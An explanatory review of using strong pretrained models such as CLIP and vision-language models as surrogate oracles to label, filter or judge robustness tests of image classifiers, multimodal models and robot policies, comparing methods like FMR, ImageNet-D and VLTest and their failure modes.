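# Using a strong model as the reference for testing other models' robustness, and the limits of doing so

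## What it means to use one model to test another

A machine-learning model is robust if it stays accurate or behaves safely when inputs differ from those its developers used to build it. A classifier that recognises dogs in clear photographs may fail on the same dogs in fog, in a charcoal drawing or behind a scratched lens. Testing robustness requires unfamiliar inputs and a source of correct answers for them. People used to provide those answers, but researchers now often use a strong pretrained model to supply them, select the test inputs, or grade the tested model's outputs. A model used this way is a surrogate oracle, a stand-in for careful human judgement. Researchers use surrogate oracles to test image classifiers, language models and image generators, largely because human labelling is slow and expensive.

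### Fixed benchmarks

Researchers usually score an image classifier on a benchmark, a fixed set of images labeled by people. ImageNet, the best known, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes such as goldfinch and hermit crab. The score is accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's answer matches the label. To measure robustness, researchers use altered versions of the benchmark images. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, adds noise, blur, artificial weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Each altered photograph keeps its original label, so nobody has to label it again.

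Such a set stays the same after publication, which becomes a problem once a whole field ranks its methods on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* that repeated ranking on one set eventually selects the methods that fit that set, which may not be the ones that work best in the real world. They take this point from statistics textbooks and do not measure the effect.

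Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained a small network repeatedly, each time distorting the training images with a different combination of nine simple changes to geometry and colour. They then tested it on the 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C. For 12 of the 15, the network made fewer errors the more closely the training distortions resembled the test damage, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match). For instance, training on shifted, overlaid copies of an image helped with motion blur, even though the training included no motion blur, because overlaid copies look blurred. When Mintun and colleagues chose new kinds of damage unlike those in the benchmark, training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse, though some still beat ordinary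 training. So only part of the progress on these benchmarks was a real gain in robustness, and the rest was a fit to the benchmarks.

Larger training sets have since made ImageNet-C a weaker test, too. Models now learn from huge, barely filtered collections of web images, many of them blurred or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found counterparts of ImageNet-C's damage in one such collection, LAION-400M. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model can handle unfamiliar damage, or that it saw similar damage in training.

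A fixed set also covers only the variations its makers thought of or collected. To go beyond the usual variations, Li and colleagues designed LAION-C, which uses six distortions so artificial that they hardly occur online. One large model scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs in 16 broad classes, 88.2% when a checkerboard of light and dark squares lay over the photograph, and 24.6% when small pictures covered parts of it like stickers. A benchmark without the sticker distortion would not have revealed that last drop. LAION-C is itself a fixed set, and its makers ask others not to train on it.

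### Altering images, and when the label stops being true

A tester can instead make new images on demand by altering old ones. The test is valid only if the altered image still belongs to the same class as the original, a condition called label preservation. Adding a faint speckle to a photograph of a cat preserves the label but tests the model very little. Heavier repainting tests it more, but past some point the image no longer shows a recognisable cat, and the tester still grades the model against the label "cat".

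The common safeguard is a cap on the size of the change, such as how many pixels may differ or how far any pixel's brightness may move. But a change within the cap can still alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any change within a certain brightness limit. Within the same limit, they altered digits by hand so that people read a different number. On those images the classifier's label matched theirs 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original digit. The guarantee held, but the original label was no longer correct, and a test that assumes the label survives every small change would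 have counted those answers as successes.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose a distance always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Anyone who had it could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example per class, by giving each new image the class of its nearest example. So no simple formula can certify in general that an altered image kept its label, and a person or a model has to recognise what the image shows.

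### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before it arose for image classifiers. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right output for an input that nobody has tried before; producing the inputs is comparatively easy. The problem is worst for programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict, but they add that it is unavailable outside trivial cases. Every working oracle falls short of this ideal, either by accepting wrong behaviour or by rejecting correct behaviour.

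In machine learning, the labelled data usually serves as the oracle, and it can be wrong too. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a bucket full of oranges. "Bucket" and "orange" are both sensible answers, but if a benchmark allows only one label per image, one of them is marked wrong.

One old way to test programs without knowing the correct answers is to compare several that do the same job. If one self-driving system steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one is probably wrong, and no person had to label the image to show this. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to search for inputs on which neural networks disagree, and labels them by majority vote. The method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since different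 teams build and train their networks independently. Their reasoning assumes that such networks rarely make the same mistakes, and this assumption matters much more when the majority vote is treated as the correct answer.

Metamorphic testing, introduced by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) in *Metamorphic Testing*, needs only one program. The tester checks a relation that must hold between its outputs. On a map of two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A, so two different lengths expose an error even if nobody knows the true one. The relation need not be mathematical. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) gives the example of a search engine, which should return more results for "software" than for "software testing". Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, describe tests for self-driving cars in which the steering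 angle should stay roughly the same when only the weather in the image changes.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this approach scales well, because a computer can check relations in bulk without anyone inspecting the outputs. But a program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, a route finder that always returns zero gives the same length in both directions. For images, the natural relation is that a given change should not alter the class. This is label preservation again, so someone still has to know that the change was harmless.

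### Three jobs for an oracle

A surrogate oracle handles the part these methods leave open. It can play three roles, and its mistakes do different damage in each.

The oracle can serve as a labeller, supplying the answers that are treated as correct. Suppose a tester has ten thousand unlabelled wildlife photographs. The oracle names the animal in each, and the tested model scores a point whenever it gives the same name. If the oracle mistakes a coyote for a dog, a model that answers "coyote" gets no point, and a model that makes the same mistake gets one.

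An oracle used as a filter checks images that already have a label. For example, a photograph of a cat is redrawn as a woodcut, and the woodcut is kept only if the oracle still classifies it as a cat. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang et al.) uses the oracle this way, and defines a model's robustness score as its accuracy on the accepted images divided by its accuracy on the original test set. If the oracle wrongly accepts an image that no longer shows a cat, the tested model is marked wrong for a correct answer. The oracle can also wrongly reject valid images, and because these are the ones it finds hard, the test becomes biased towards images it finds easy.

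The oracle acts as a judge when there is no short correct answer to match. For example, if a chatbot replies to a request for bomb-making instructions with three paragraphs, the judge has to decide whether they amount to real help. Its verdict is the score, so any error in the verdict is an error in the score. A judge that is too strict with every model shifts all the scores but may leave the ranking intact, while one that is strict with some models and lenient with others changes the ranking too. A model judge resembles the program checkers used in older software, which are small programs that verify another program's output, except that neither of the model's verdicts is proof. Chen and colleagues note that a checker's rejection proves an error, while its acceptance proves nothing.

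### CLIP

Many of the experiments on image oracles rely on CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity of the two lists, treated as vectors, is the cosine of the angle between them. A training batch of N pairs has N² possible matches between an image and a text, of which N are correct. Training raises the similarity of those N and lowers that of the other N² − N.

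This gives a classifier for any set of classes without further training, a practice known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a goldfinch", and the model picks the class whose sentence lies closest to the image:

predicted class of x = the class c with the largest cos(I(x), T(c))

where I(x) is the list for the image and T(c) the list for the sentence. On ImageNet this reached 76.2% accuracy, about as good as a well-known older network that had learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, none of which CLIP's developers used. Accuracy also held up better on new kinds of pictures. For models trained on ImageNet, accuracy drops sharply on sketches, artistic renditions and oddly posed objects, and CLIP models closed up to 75% of that gap. A reference for robustness tests ought to have this property, which explains much of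 CLIP's appeal. The figures date from 2021, and stronger models have long since appeared.

CLIP's answers as an oracle depend on the wording of the sentences. ImageNet has both cranes that lift loads and cranes that fly, and the word "crane" alone does not separate them. Better wording, and averaging over 80 phrasings, raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five percentage points. Two testers using the same CLIP model can therefore get different answers if they word the sentences differently. CLIP's reliability also varies widely with the task. Radford and colleagues found it weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and recognising German traffic signs, tasks that people without special training can often do well. But when identifying 37 breeds of cat and dog, CLIP was right 93.5% of the time, while people were right 53.7% of the time with no example pictures and 75.7% with one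 per breed.

### What a score against a model measures

A model's score against a labelling oracle measures how often the model agrees with the oracle. Suppose an oracle labels 1,000 images and gets 900 right. A flawless model would score 90%, while a model that copied all the oracle's labels, including the mistakes, would score 100%. In practice, the gap between a model's score and its true accuracy depends on how good the oracle is and whether the model shares the oracle's mistakes. A weak oracle can even rank the worse of two models first.

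Even when people supply the labels and the oracle only filters the images, no tested model can score higher than the oracle. The test keeps an image only if the oracle's answer matches the label, so the oracle is right on every image that remains. A model that correctly recognises images the oracle gets wrong receives no credit for them, because those images are left out of the test.

Using people as the reference raises the same difficulty. Li and colleagues showed distorted photographs to 19 students in 11,400 laboratory trials. With stickers, overlaid geometric shapes or the checkerboard of light and dark, the best model did far better than the best student, though the students had 2.5 seconds per image and might have done better with more time. The study could detect the model's lead only because the labels came from the undistorted originals. If the students' answers had been the labels,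 every image that a model recognised and the students did not would have counted as the model's error.

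## How test images are generated and checked by an oracle

Zhang and colleagues posted a complete method for filtering test images with an oracle in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. In their method, a generator repaints a labelled photograph in small steps, each meant to make it harder for the tested model. After every step, three pretrained models vote on whether the picture still shows the same kind of object. Other researchers have since combined generators, people and oracles in different orders, and the order influences which of the oracle's mistakes affect the score.

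### A search under the oracle's veto

Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for a robustness test set. Every image must still belong to the class its label names. The images must expose faults in the tested model. The tester should also generate new images, preferably with the tested model in mind, so that nobody can tune a method to a published set. Because the large changes that expose faults can also make the label wrong, the method looks for faults only among images whose labels are still correct.

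Suppose a photograph x has the label y. Write θ for the tested model, h for the oracle and x′ for the altered image. The generator looks for:

the x′ with the largest loss(θ(x′), y), such that h(x′) = y, within B steps

The loss grows as the tested model gives less probability to the correct label, so raising it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The condition h(x′) = y replaces the cap on pixel changes used in older tests. Texture, colour and even shape may change, provided the oracle still assigns the original class. The limit on the number of steps also keeps the image from differing too much from the photograph.

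For each photograph, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The generator makes a slightly altered version of the photograph.
2. The oracle classifies it. If the answer differs from the label, the procedure gives up and puts the unaltered photograph in the test set.
3. If the answer matches the label, the generator alters the accepted version a little more, and the oracle classifies the result.
4. As long as the oracle's answer matches the label, each new version replaces the last one and step 3 repeats, until the budget of steps runs out.
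5. If the oracle rejects a version, the procedure returns to the last accepted one, stops, and puts that one in the test set under the original label.

For example, the oracle might accept 30 versions of a cat photograph and classify the next one as a fox. The test then uses the thirtieth version, with the label "cat".

The generator keeps producing new versions of an image until the oracle rejects one or the budget runs out, even if the tested model has already failed on an earlier version. If a rejection ends the search, the final image is one step short of the point where the oracle's answer changed. Oracles are likely to be least reliable near that point, so the method tends to collect images for which the oracle's approval is least trustworthy.

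If the oracle rejects the first step, the unaltered photograph goes into the test set. The tested model will usually classify it correctly, which would raise the score even though the photograph doesn't test robustness. Zhang and colleagues define their score over successfully altered images only, which would exclude such photographs. In their main experiments, the oracle accepted the first step for every photograph, so this problem did not occur.

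### The generator, the guide and the vote

The generator is VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and rebuilds the image from them. Each code stands for a visual pattern from a fixed vocabulary, so changing codes alters textures and shapes, whereas changing individual pixels would mostly add noise. The tested model's gradient guides the search by giving the direction in which a small change to the compressed image raises the loss fastest. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, so this version of the method cannot test a model available only through an online service. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and up to 50 steps to balance the amount of change against computing time.

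The oracle consists of CLIP, another image-text model called CoCa, and a ConvNeXt classifier trained to withstand deliberate attacks. The text for each class in CLIP is "an image of" followed by the class name. An image passes if at least two of the three models give it its original label. Zhang and colleagues added CoCa and ConvNeXt because CLIP alone makes too many mistakes on ordinary test sets, though a vote helps only where the three do not make the same mistake. Paid human labellers could also serve as the oracle, but they would cost much more.

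The search uses the tested model's gradient, so it is not optimized to fool the oracle. A search aimed at CLIP itself does fool it. In a small trial by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP's probability for the correct class fell from 0.67 to 0.18 over 80 steps, while its probability for a wrong class chosen in advance rose from 0.01 to 0.33. Testing a close relative of CLIP could have a similar effect by accident, since images that fool one model often fool similar ones. The oracle would then accept images even though its own probability for the wrong class had also risen, and only the vote of the other two models would protect against this.

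The search took 14.6 hours on a single graphics processor to test one network on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues cut this to 11.4 hours by freezing more than 99% of the dimensions of VQGAN's compressed image and changing only those that seemed to carry style. They hoped this would also leave the objects unchanged and waste less work on images the oracle rejects. To find the style dimensions, they trained a simple classifier to tell original images from restyled ones. It scored only 69% on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%, so the separation of style from content is rough.

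Some of the resulting images look unnatural because the search doesn't reward realism. Zhang and colleagues accept this, since they aim to expose models that rely on misleading cues such as texture. An unnatural image is a fair test if people can still recognise the object, but the method checks this only through the vote.

### Perturbed accuracy and FMR

The score combines two accuracies of the tested model. Standard accuracy (SA) is its accuracy on the clean test set. Perturbed accuracy (PA) is its accuracy on the altered images that the oracle accepted. Foundation model-oriented robustness (FMR) is their ratio:

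FMR = PA / SA × 100%

ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had an SA of 76.26% and a PA of 30.59% on ImageNet. Its FMR is therefore 30.59 / 76.26 = 40.11%, so it kept about two fifths of its accuracy. Dividing by SA prevents a model from looking robust merely because it was more accurate to begin with.

The labels still come from ImageNet. The oracle only filters images, so it scores 100% on those it accepts, and Zhang and colleagues interpret a model's FMR as the model's distance from that standard. SA and PA cover the same photographs only if the oracle accepts an altered version of every one. If many photographs have no accepted version, FMR compares accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on altered versions of a subset.

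The oracle's rejections can change a network's measured robustness. Zhang and colleagues generated test images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, using the usual step size and then one a hundred times larger, 0.1. With small steps, the validation rate, which is the share of images the oracle accepted, was 100% in every class. With large steps it fell to 81.63% overall, but to 48% for primates and only 95.33% for dogs. The tested network's FMR rose from 27.11% to 62.21% on primates and stayed at about 18% on dogs. The same network scored higher on primates because the oracle had rejected about half of the primate images and the remaining ones were easy.

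Zhang and colleagues blame CLIP's training data, which cover some classes better than others. The larger steps may also have made many of the primates unrecognizable, in which case CLIP's rejections were correct. The validation rate cannot show whether this happened, because it records only which images CLIP accepted. For the same reason, a 100% rate with a small first step of 0.001 is weak evidence that the images still matched their labels.

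### Drawing new images and keeping the failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) created test images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, instead of starting from photographs. Its prompts, such as "A backpack in the wheat field" and "A knitted backpack", combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Each picture is labeled with the object in its prompt, so the label is correct only if Stable Diffusion drew that object.

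Most of the pictures were too easy to make a useful test. A large CLIP model recognised the object in about 94% of them, compared with 74.64% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Zhang, Pan and colleagues therefore kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet50 all got wrong. They call these four "surrogate models" because they stand in for future models. Their role is the reverse of a filtering oracle's, which is to keep the pictures it recognises. To see whether the selected pictures are also hard for other models, the team varied the number of surrogates from one to eight. The accuracy of three models outside the selection fell as the number grew, though more slowly beyond four.

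Selecting pictures that models misclassify also selects pictures with bad labels. If Stable Diffusion draws something that nobody would recognise as a backpack, all four models will probably "fail" on it, and the picture stays in the set. The roughly 6% of pictures that CLIP got wrong included both hard cases and badly drawn ones, and requiring all four models to fail does not separate them.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues had people check the pictures. Graduate students made a first pass. Then 679 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, selected the pictures they considered valid, with hidden control questions to catch careless answers. The workers' agreement was 91.09%, and the final set has 4,835 pictures. Workers could accept a picture if they recognised the labelled object or if the main object could serve the same purpose. The second condition is loose enough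 that a large spoon could pass as a ladle, and a model that answered "spoon" would then be marked wrong.

On the final set, ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet50, got 12.64% right, compared with 67.66% on ImageNet. A CLIP model outside the original four got 21.9%, compared with 67.95%. The set consists of pictures that similar models had already failed on, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail on unusual backgrounds or materials. As a control, Zhang, Pan and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, and the same CLIP model got only 11.09% right. So selection alone can produce a drop as large as the one on ImageNet-D.

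Chatbots' scores on the set have to be read differently because they come from a two-choice test. Chatbots answer in free text, so Zhang, Pan and colleagues had them choose between the correct object and the wrong one that CLIP ranked most likely. Guessing would give 50%. LLaVA, an open chatbot that accepts images, scored 49.65%, which is no better than chance, although it looks far better than ResNet101's 12.64%.

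### Confirming a failure after the model has answered

An oracle can also be used after the tested model gives an answer that looks wrong. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which take an image and a text together. These models are harder to test because a small edit can change the correct answer while leaving both the image and the text sensible. If "How many dogs are there?" becomes "How many animals are there?", for example, the model may be right to change its answer.

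VLTest starts from a dataset example with a known answer that the tested model gets right. To alter the image, it also uses VQGAN, but without a gradient. It takes the 15 most common codes in the image and replaces each with another code wherever it occurs. To alter the text, it paraphrases the sentence, substitutes single words, and keeps the results closest to the original. VLTest needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models. Simple filters then remove variants whose correct answer has probably changed. For instance, a language model checks that the old and new texts imply each other.

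If the tested model's answer then changes, Llama-4-Maverick judges the case. This vision-language model comes from a family that Duan and colleagues did not test. It receives the original example with its known answer and makes two checks in separate calls. It first checks whether the altered input is valid and still has the same correct answer, without access to the tested model's output, so that the output cannot influence the verdict. It then checks whether the output is wrong. VLTest reports a failure only if the correct answer is unchanged and the output is wrong.

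Duan and colleagues tried this on caption matching, statements about pairs of images, and questions about images. In the main experiment, the judge examined 148,314 changed answers and confirmed 121,235 (81.7%) as failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had also changed. Most of the rest were invalid inputs or correct answers that were worded differently. Counting every changed answer as a failure would have overstated the number of failures by 22%. In a smaller comparison, removing the filters lowered the share of confirmed cases from 81.6% to 71.8%.

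Nine computer science students, none of them authors, then checked samples of the judge's verdicts. Two labelled each case independently, and a third resolved disagreements. The students agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures that VLTest's default version reported, depending on the task and the type of failure, and with 85% to 95% of the rejections. Roughly one reported failure in ten was therefore not a failure, and in some categories it may have been one in five, because the samples were small. For one type of failure on pairs of images, the estimated agreement is 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75.2% to 97.1%. The judge was meant to catch changes in the correct answer, but it sometimes missed them. Duan and colleagues note that showing it the original answer may bias it towards finding the answer unchanged.

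Altering both inputs at once makes the judge's task harder. In one example, a model answered "brown" to a question about the colour of some donuts. It gave the same answer when only the shading of the image or only the wording of the question changed, but answered "yellow" when both changed. To attribute such a failure to the combination, VLTest requires correct answers on both single changes, so the judge has to be right about three altered inputs instead of one. In 8.3% of these double tests, the combination changed the correct answer even though neither edit did alone. In another 2.8%, the judge contradicted itself on a single change by ruling that the original answer was still correct and then marking that answer wrong. VLTest discards these cases, so the contradictions make it miss some real failures but do not create false ones.

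### What each method asks of the oracle

| Method | Where the correct answer comes from | What the models do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR (Zhang and colleagues) | The original photograph's label | Accept or reject each altered image | The oracle accepts an image that no longer fits its label, or rejects the hard ones |
| ImageNet-D (Zhang, Pan and colleagues) | The prompt, after a check by people | Select images by failing on them | Botched images get past the human check |
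| VLTest (Duan and colleagues) | The original example's answer | Check the answer, then grade the output | The judge misses that the correct answer changed |

FMR's oracle has the hardest task. Its three models have to recognise an object in a distorted picture, among up to 1,000 classes, as many as 50 times per photograph, and no person checks the results afterwards. VLTest's judge has an easier task because it can compare the altered input with an original whose answer it knows. It also examines only a limited number of cases, so people can practically check a sample. In ImageNet-D, the four models do not need to be accurate because the labels do not depend on their answers. If they fail on a picture for a bad reason, people have more pictures to sort through.

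The methods also differ in how they treat a model that is better than the oracle. Like any test with a filtering oracle, FMR gives such a model no credit for its advantage. On ImageNet-D, a better model can score far above the four selecting models, which all score zero. VLTest gives a better model some credit, because fewer wrong answers mean fewer failures, but when a correct answer depends on a detail that the judge misses, the judge may count it as a failure.

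FMR and VLTest both check whether a model changes its answer when it should not, and both discard any input whose correct answer has changed. They therefore cannot catch a model that keeps its old answer when the correct one is different. The digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined had this fault. To catch it, an oracle would have to detect that the correct answer has changed and supply the new one, instead of only filtering out the input.

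### Judging robots from video

Robot testing has no labelled original. When a robot arm tries to put a can in a basket, no earlier example shows what the attempt should look like, so somebody has to watch and decide whether it worked. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to two vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test set had 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of them showing successful attempts. Each model received the frames in order and the robot's instruction, and answered "Successful" or "Failure".

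In the table, precision is the share of attempts the model passed that were successful, and recall is the share of successful attempts that it passed. Since half the videos show successful attempts, a model that passed everything would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.

| Task | GPT-4.1 precision | GPT-4.1 recall | Gemini precision | Gemini recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
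| Pick up an object | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Put an object in a container | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Put an object on another | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The two models err in opposite directions. On the task of moving one object near another, GPT-4.1 passed only a quarter of the successful attempts. Gemini passed most of them, but its figures imply that it also passed more than half of the failed ones. A tester looking for faults would miss many with Gemini and waste time on false alarms with GPT-4.1. Saurabh and colleagues first tried four open models, which were useless because they passed every video. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. The models often passed attempts that almost succeeded, and they passed some in which the arm handled the wrong object, such as a Coca-Cola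 can when the instruction asked for a Pepsi.

Both models were also confident when they were wrong. GPT-4.1 gave its success-or-failure verdicts an average probability of at least 0.97 on every task, and Gemini gave almost exactly 1. Saurabh and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.31 between the models' uncertainty and the size of their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. A tester therefore cannot rely on the models' confidence to decide which verdicts a person should check.

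*MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write the oracle instead of using them as the oracle. It splits an instruction into steps and writes a small check for each one. For example, "Store the bottle of water in the fridge" becomes opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door. The checks call simulator functions that return facts such as whether the door is open or the gripper is touching the bottle. One model drafts the steps and checks, others criticise them, and another decides whether they need more work. Once the checks are finished, no model has to interpret what happened in a test, and an engineer can read the code that produced the verdict.

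Valle and colleagues compared these generated oracles with ones handwritten by the developers of two robot benchmarks. The handwritten oracles check only the final state, so they can detect that the bottle is not in the fridge but not why. Over 2,814 test runs, the two kinds gave the same verdict 91% of the time (98% on one benchmark and 87% on the other). In a sample of 336 failed runs, the generated oracles identified the step that had gone wrong 78% of the time, judged against manual inspection. These figures exclude generated oracles that did not run at all, about a fifth of them on one benchmark and 7% on the other.

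Valle and colleagues inspected the 263 disagreements and traced most of them to the simulator's functions and physics, which sometimes misreported the state of an object. They had already corrected two faulty functions before the final runs. An engineer can trace a written oracle's wrong verdict to a particular line of code and fix it, which is much harder when the verdict comes from a model watching a video. But this approach needs a simulator that tracks every object, and nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a repainted photograph still shows a cat.

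## What the experiments on image classifiers found

Zhang and colleagues ran their oracle-filtered test on four image sets, from handwritten digits to the full ImageNet, and published the results in 2023 and 2024. The classifiers they tested date from those years or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best models. The side experiments are still useful because several show how the method itself affects a score.

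On ImageNet, ResNet50 had an FMR of 40.11. Swin, a transformer network that uses attention to relate distant parts of an image, had an FMR of 67.26. Both are far below the oracle's score, which is 100 by construction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on more varied data would narrow the gap, since the oracle's models learned from such data, but they leave open when and why more data helps.

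The researchers attribute Swin's lead to its large number of attention heads, parallel units that tend to focus on different parts of an object. To test this, they trained four versions of Swin with different numbers of heads and about 88 million parameters each. FMR rose from 64.85 with the fewest heads to 69.97 with the most, while clean accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 82.0%. But even the version with the fewest heads beat ResNet50 by almost 25 points, so the number of heads explains little of that gap. The version with the same number of heads as the Swin in the main results scored 69.73, compared with 67.26 for that Swin. This difference is about half the gap between the versions with the fewest and the most heads.

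### Networks trained to be robust

Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet50 networks trained to be more robust. Their clean accuracies are nearly the same, 76.2% to 76.7%, so their FMR scores differ almost entirely because of perturbed accuracy (PA). The table compares FMR with accuracy on ImageNet-C, the fixed benchmark of damaged photographs.

| Training method | What the network trains on | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | FMR |
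|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | Ordinary photographs | 39.20 | 40.11 |
| Adversarial noise training (ANT) | Noise designed to fool the network | 50.41 | 40.14 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) | Photographs repainted in the style of paintings | 45.19 | 40.07 |
| ANT and SIN | Both of these | 52.60 | 40.77 |
| DeepAugment | Photographs distorted by other networks | 52.60 | 43.59 |
| AugMix | Blends of simple distortions | 48.31 | 50.68 |
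| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both of these | 58.10 | 55.56 |
| Discrete adversarial training (DAT) | Photographs altered through VQGAN | 68.00 | 68.66 |

SIN training beat plain training by six points on ImageNet-C, but its FMR was no better. ANT had an even larger lead on ImageNet-C, which also disappeared under FMR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods had been fitted to ImageNet-C and that relying on a fixed benchmark can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

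Another possible explanation for the result is that training makes a network better at handling fog and noise without protecting it against changes aimed at its weak points. ImageNet-C applies the same damage whichever network is being tested, while the FMR search uses the tested network's own gradient to find changes that hurt its performance. If so, the gain on ImageNet-C would be real but would not show up in FMR. Mintun and colleagues tested for overfitting more directly by choosing new kinds of damage that were not aimed at any network.

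The two rankings also agree more than the SIN result suggests, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 over the eight rows. AugMix changes position the most, from third lowest on ImageNet-C to third highest on FMR. SIN ranks just below plain ResNet50, but their PA differs by only 0.04 percentage points, which is too small to be meaningful. That difference would be 20 images out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's standard test set.

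### Replacing the generator

A ranking might depend on the kind of changes VQGAN makes, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with other generators. Those in the table are two diffusion models (ADM and Improved DDPM), which build images by removing noise step by step, Efficient-VDVAE, which like VQGAN rebuilds images from a compressed form, and StyleGAN-XL.

| Training method | ADM | Improved DDPM | Efficient-VDVAE | StyleGAN-XL |
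|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 42.43 | 41.21 | 39.71 | 41.50 |
| ANT | 41.80 | 42.67 | 41.03 | 41.88 |
| SIN | 42.20 | 42.04 | 40.86 | 41.17 |
| ANT and SIN | 42.58 | 43.93 | 42.85 | 43.29 |
| DeepAugment | 43.69 | 45.10 | 44.36 | 45.19 |
| AugMix | 51.44 | 52.34 | 52.07 | 51.22 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 56.64 | 56.30 | 53.89 | 54.39 |

The top four methods keep their order with every generator. The order of the bottom three varies, and SIN beats plain ResNet50 with two of the four generators. So SIN and ANT bring little or no gain on this test whichever generator is used, but SIN does not consistently make a network worse.

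The comparison omits DAT, although DAT had the highest FMR of the eight and its score could fall the most with a different generator. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. For each training photograph, DAT computes the change that would most raise the network's loss, adds a small amount of it, passes the result through VQGAN, and trains the network on the output. The FMR test also follows the tested network's gradient and produces its images with VQGAN. A DAT network has therefore been trained on something very close to the test, although the two use different versions of VQGAN by default and the test takes up to 50 steps where DAT takes one.

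DAT raised PA by 22 points on the FMR test, but its gains on other tests were much smaller. Mao and colleagues report that it raised ResNet50's accuracy from 24.09% to 27.27% on sketches and from 36.17% to 41.90% on artistic renditions. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix did better than DAT on both (32.62% and 46.77%), but its FMR was 13 points lower than DAT's.

The ImageNet-C figures for DAT are inconsistent. Mao and colleagues use the benchmark's standard error score, in which lower is better, and report a small improvement from 76.70 to 74.16 for ResNet50. A score of 74.16 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 41%, but the FMR results list 68.00%. Zhang and colleagues may have tested a different DAT network, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, DAT's row is weak evidence that the FMR ranking matches any other ranking.

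In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on images from their own generation process. Its FMR was 78.61, compared with about 58 for an ordinary network, when each was tested on images made to fool it. The extra training also cut clean accuracy from 95.38% to 87.41%. Developers can therefore raise their scores by training against the generator, even if the test uses new images each time to stop them from memorising a published set.

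DAT's lead could also come from its training on gradient-guided changes, regardless of which generator produces them. Testing DAT with the four other generators would help to separate the two explanations. If its lead shrank to a few points, its training with VQGAN would be the likely cause.

### A different test for every network

The search produces a separate test set for each network, so a network that scores higher than another may be more robust or may have had an easier test set. To address this, Zhang and colleagues measure every network against the same oracle and divide PA by clean accuracy.

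Neither step corrects for an easier test set. Clean accuracy is measured on the unaltered photographs, so it doesn't measure how hard the altered ones are, and the oracle scores 100% on every set regardless of difficulty.

Some of the CIFAR-10 experiments are more informative because they test two networks on each other's images. In one, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, which had been trained on images with small changes to individual pixels chosen to fool it.

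| Images made to fool | FMR of the ordinary network | FMR of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 57.79 | 95.96 |
| The adversarially trained network | 62.41 | 66.18 |

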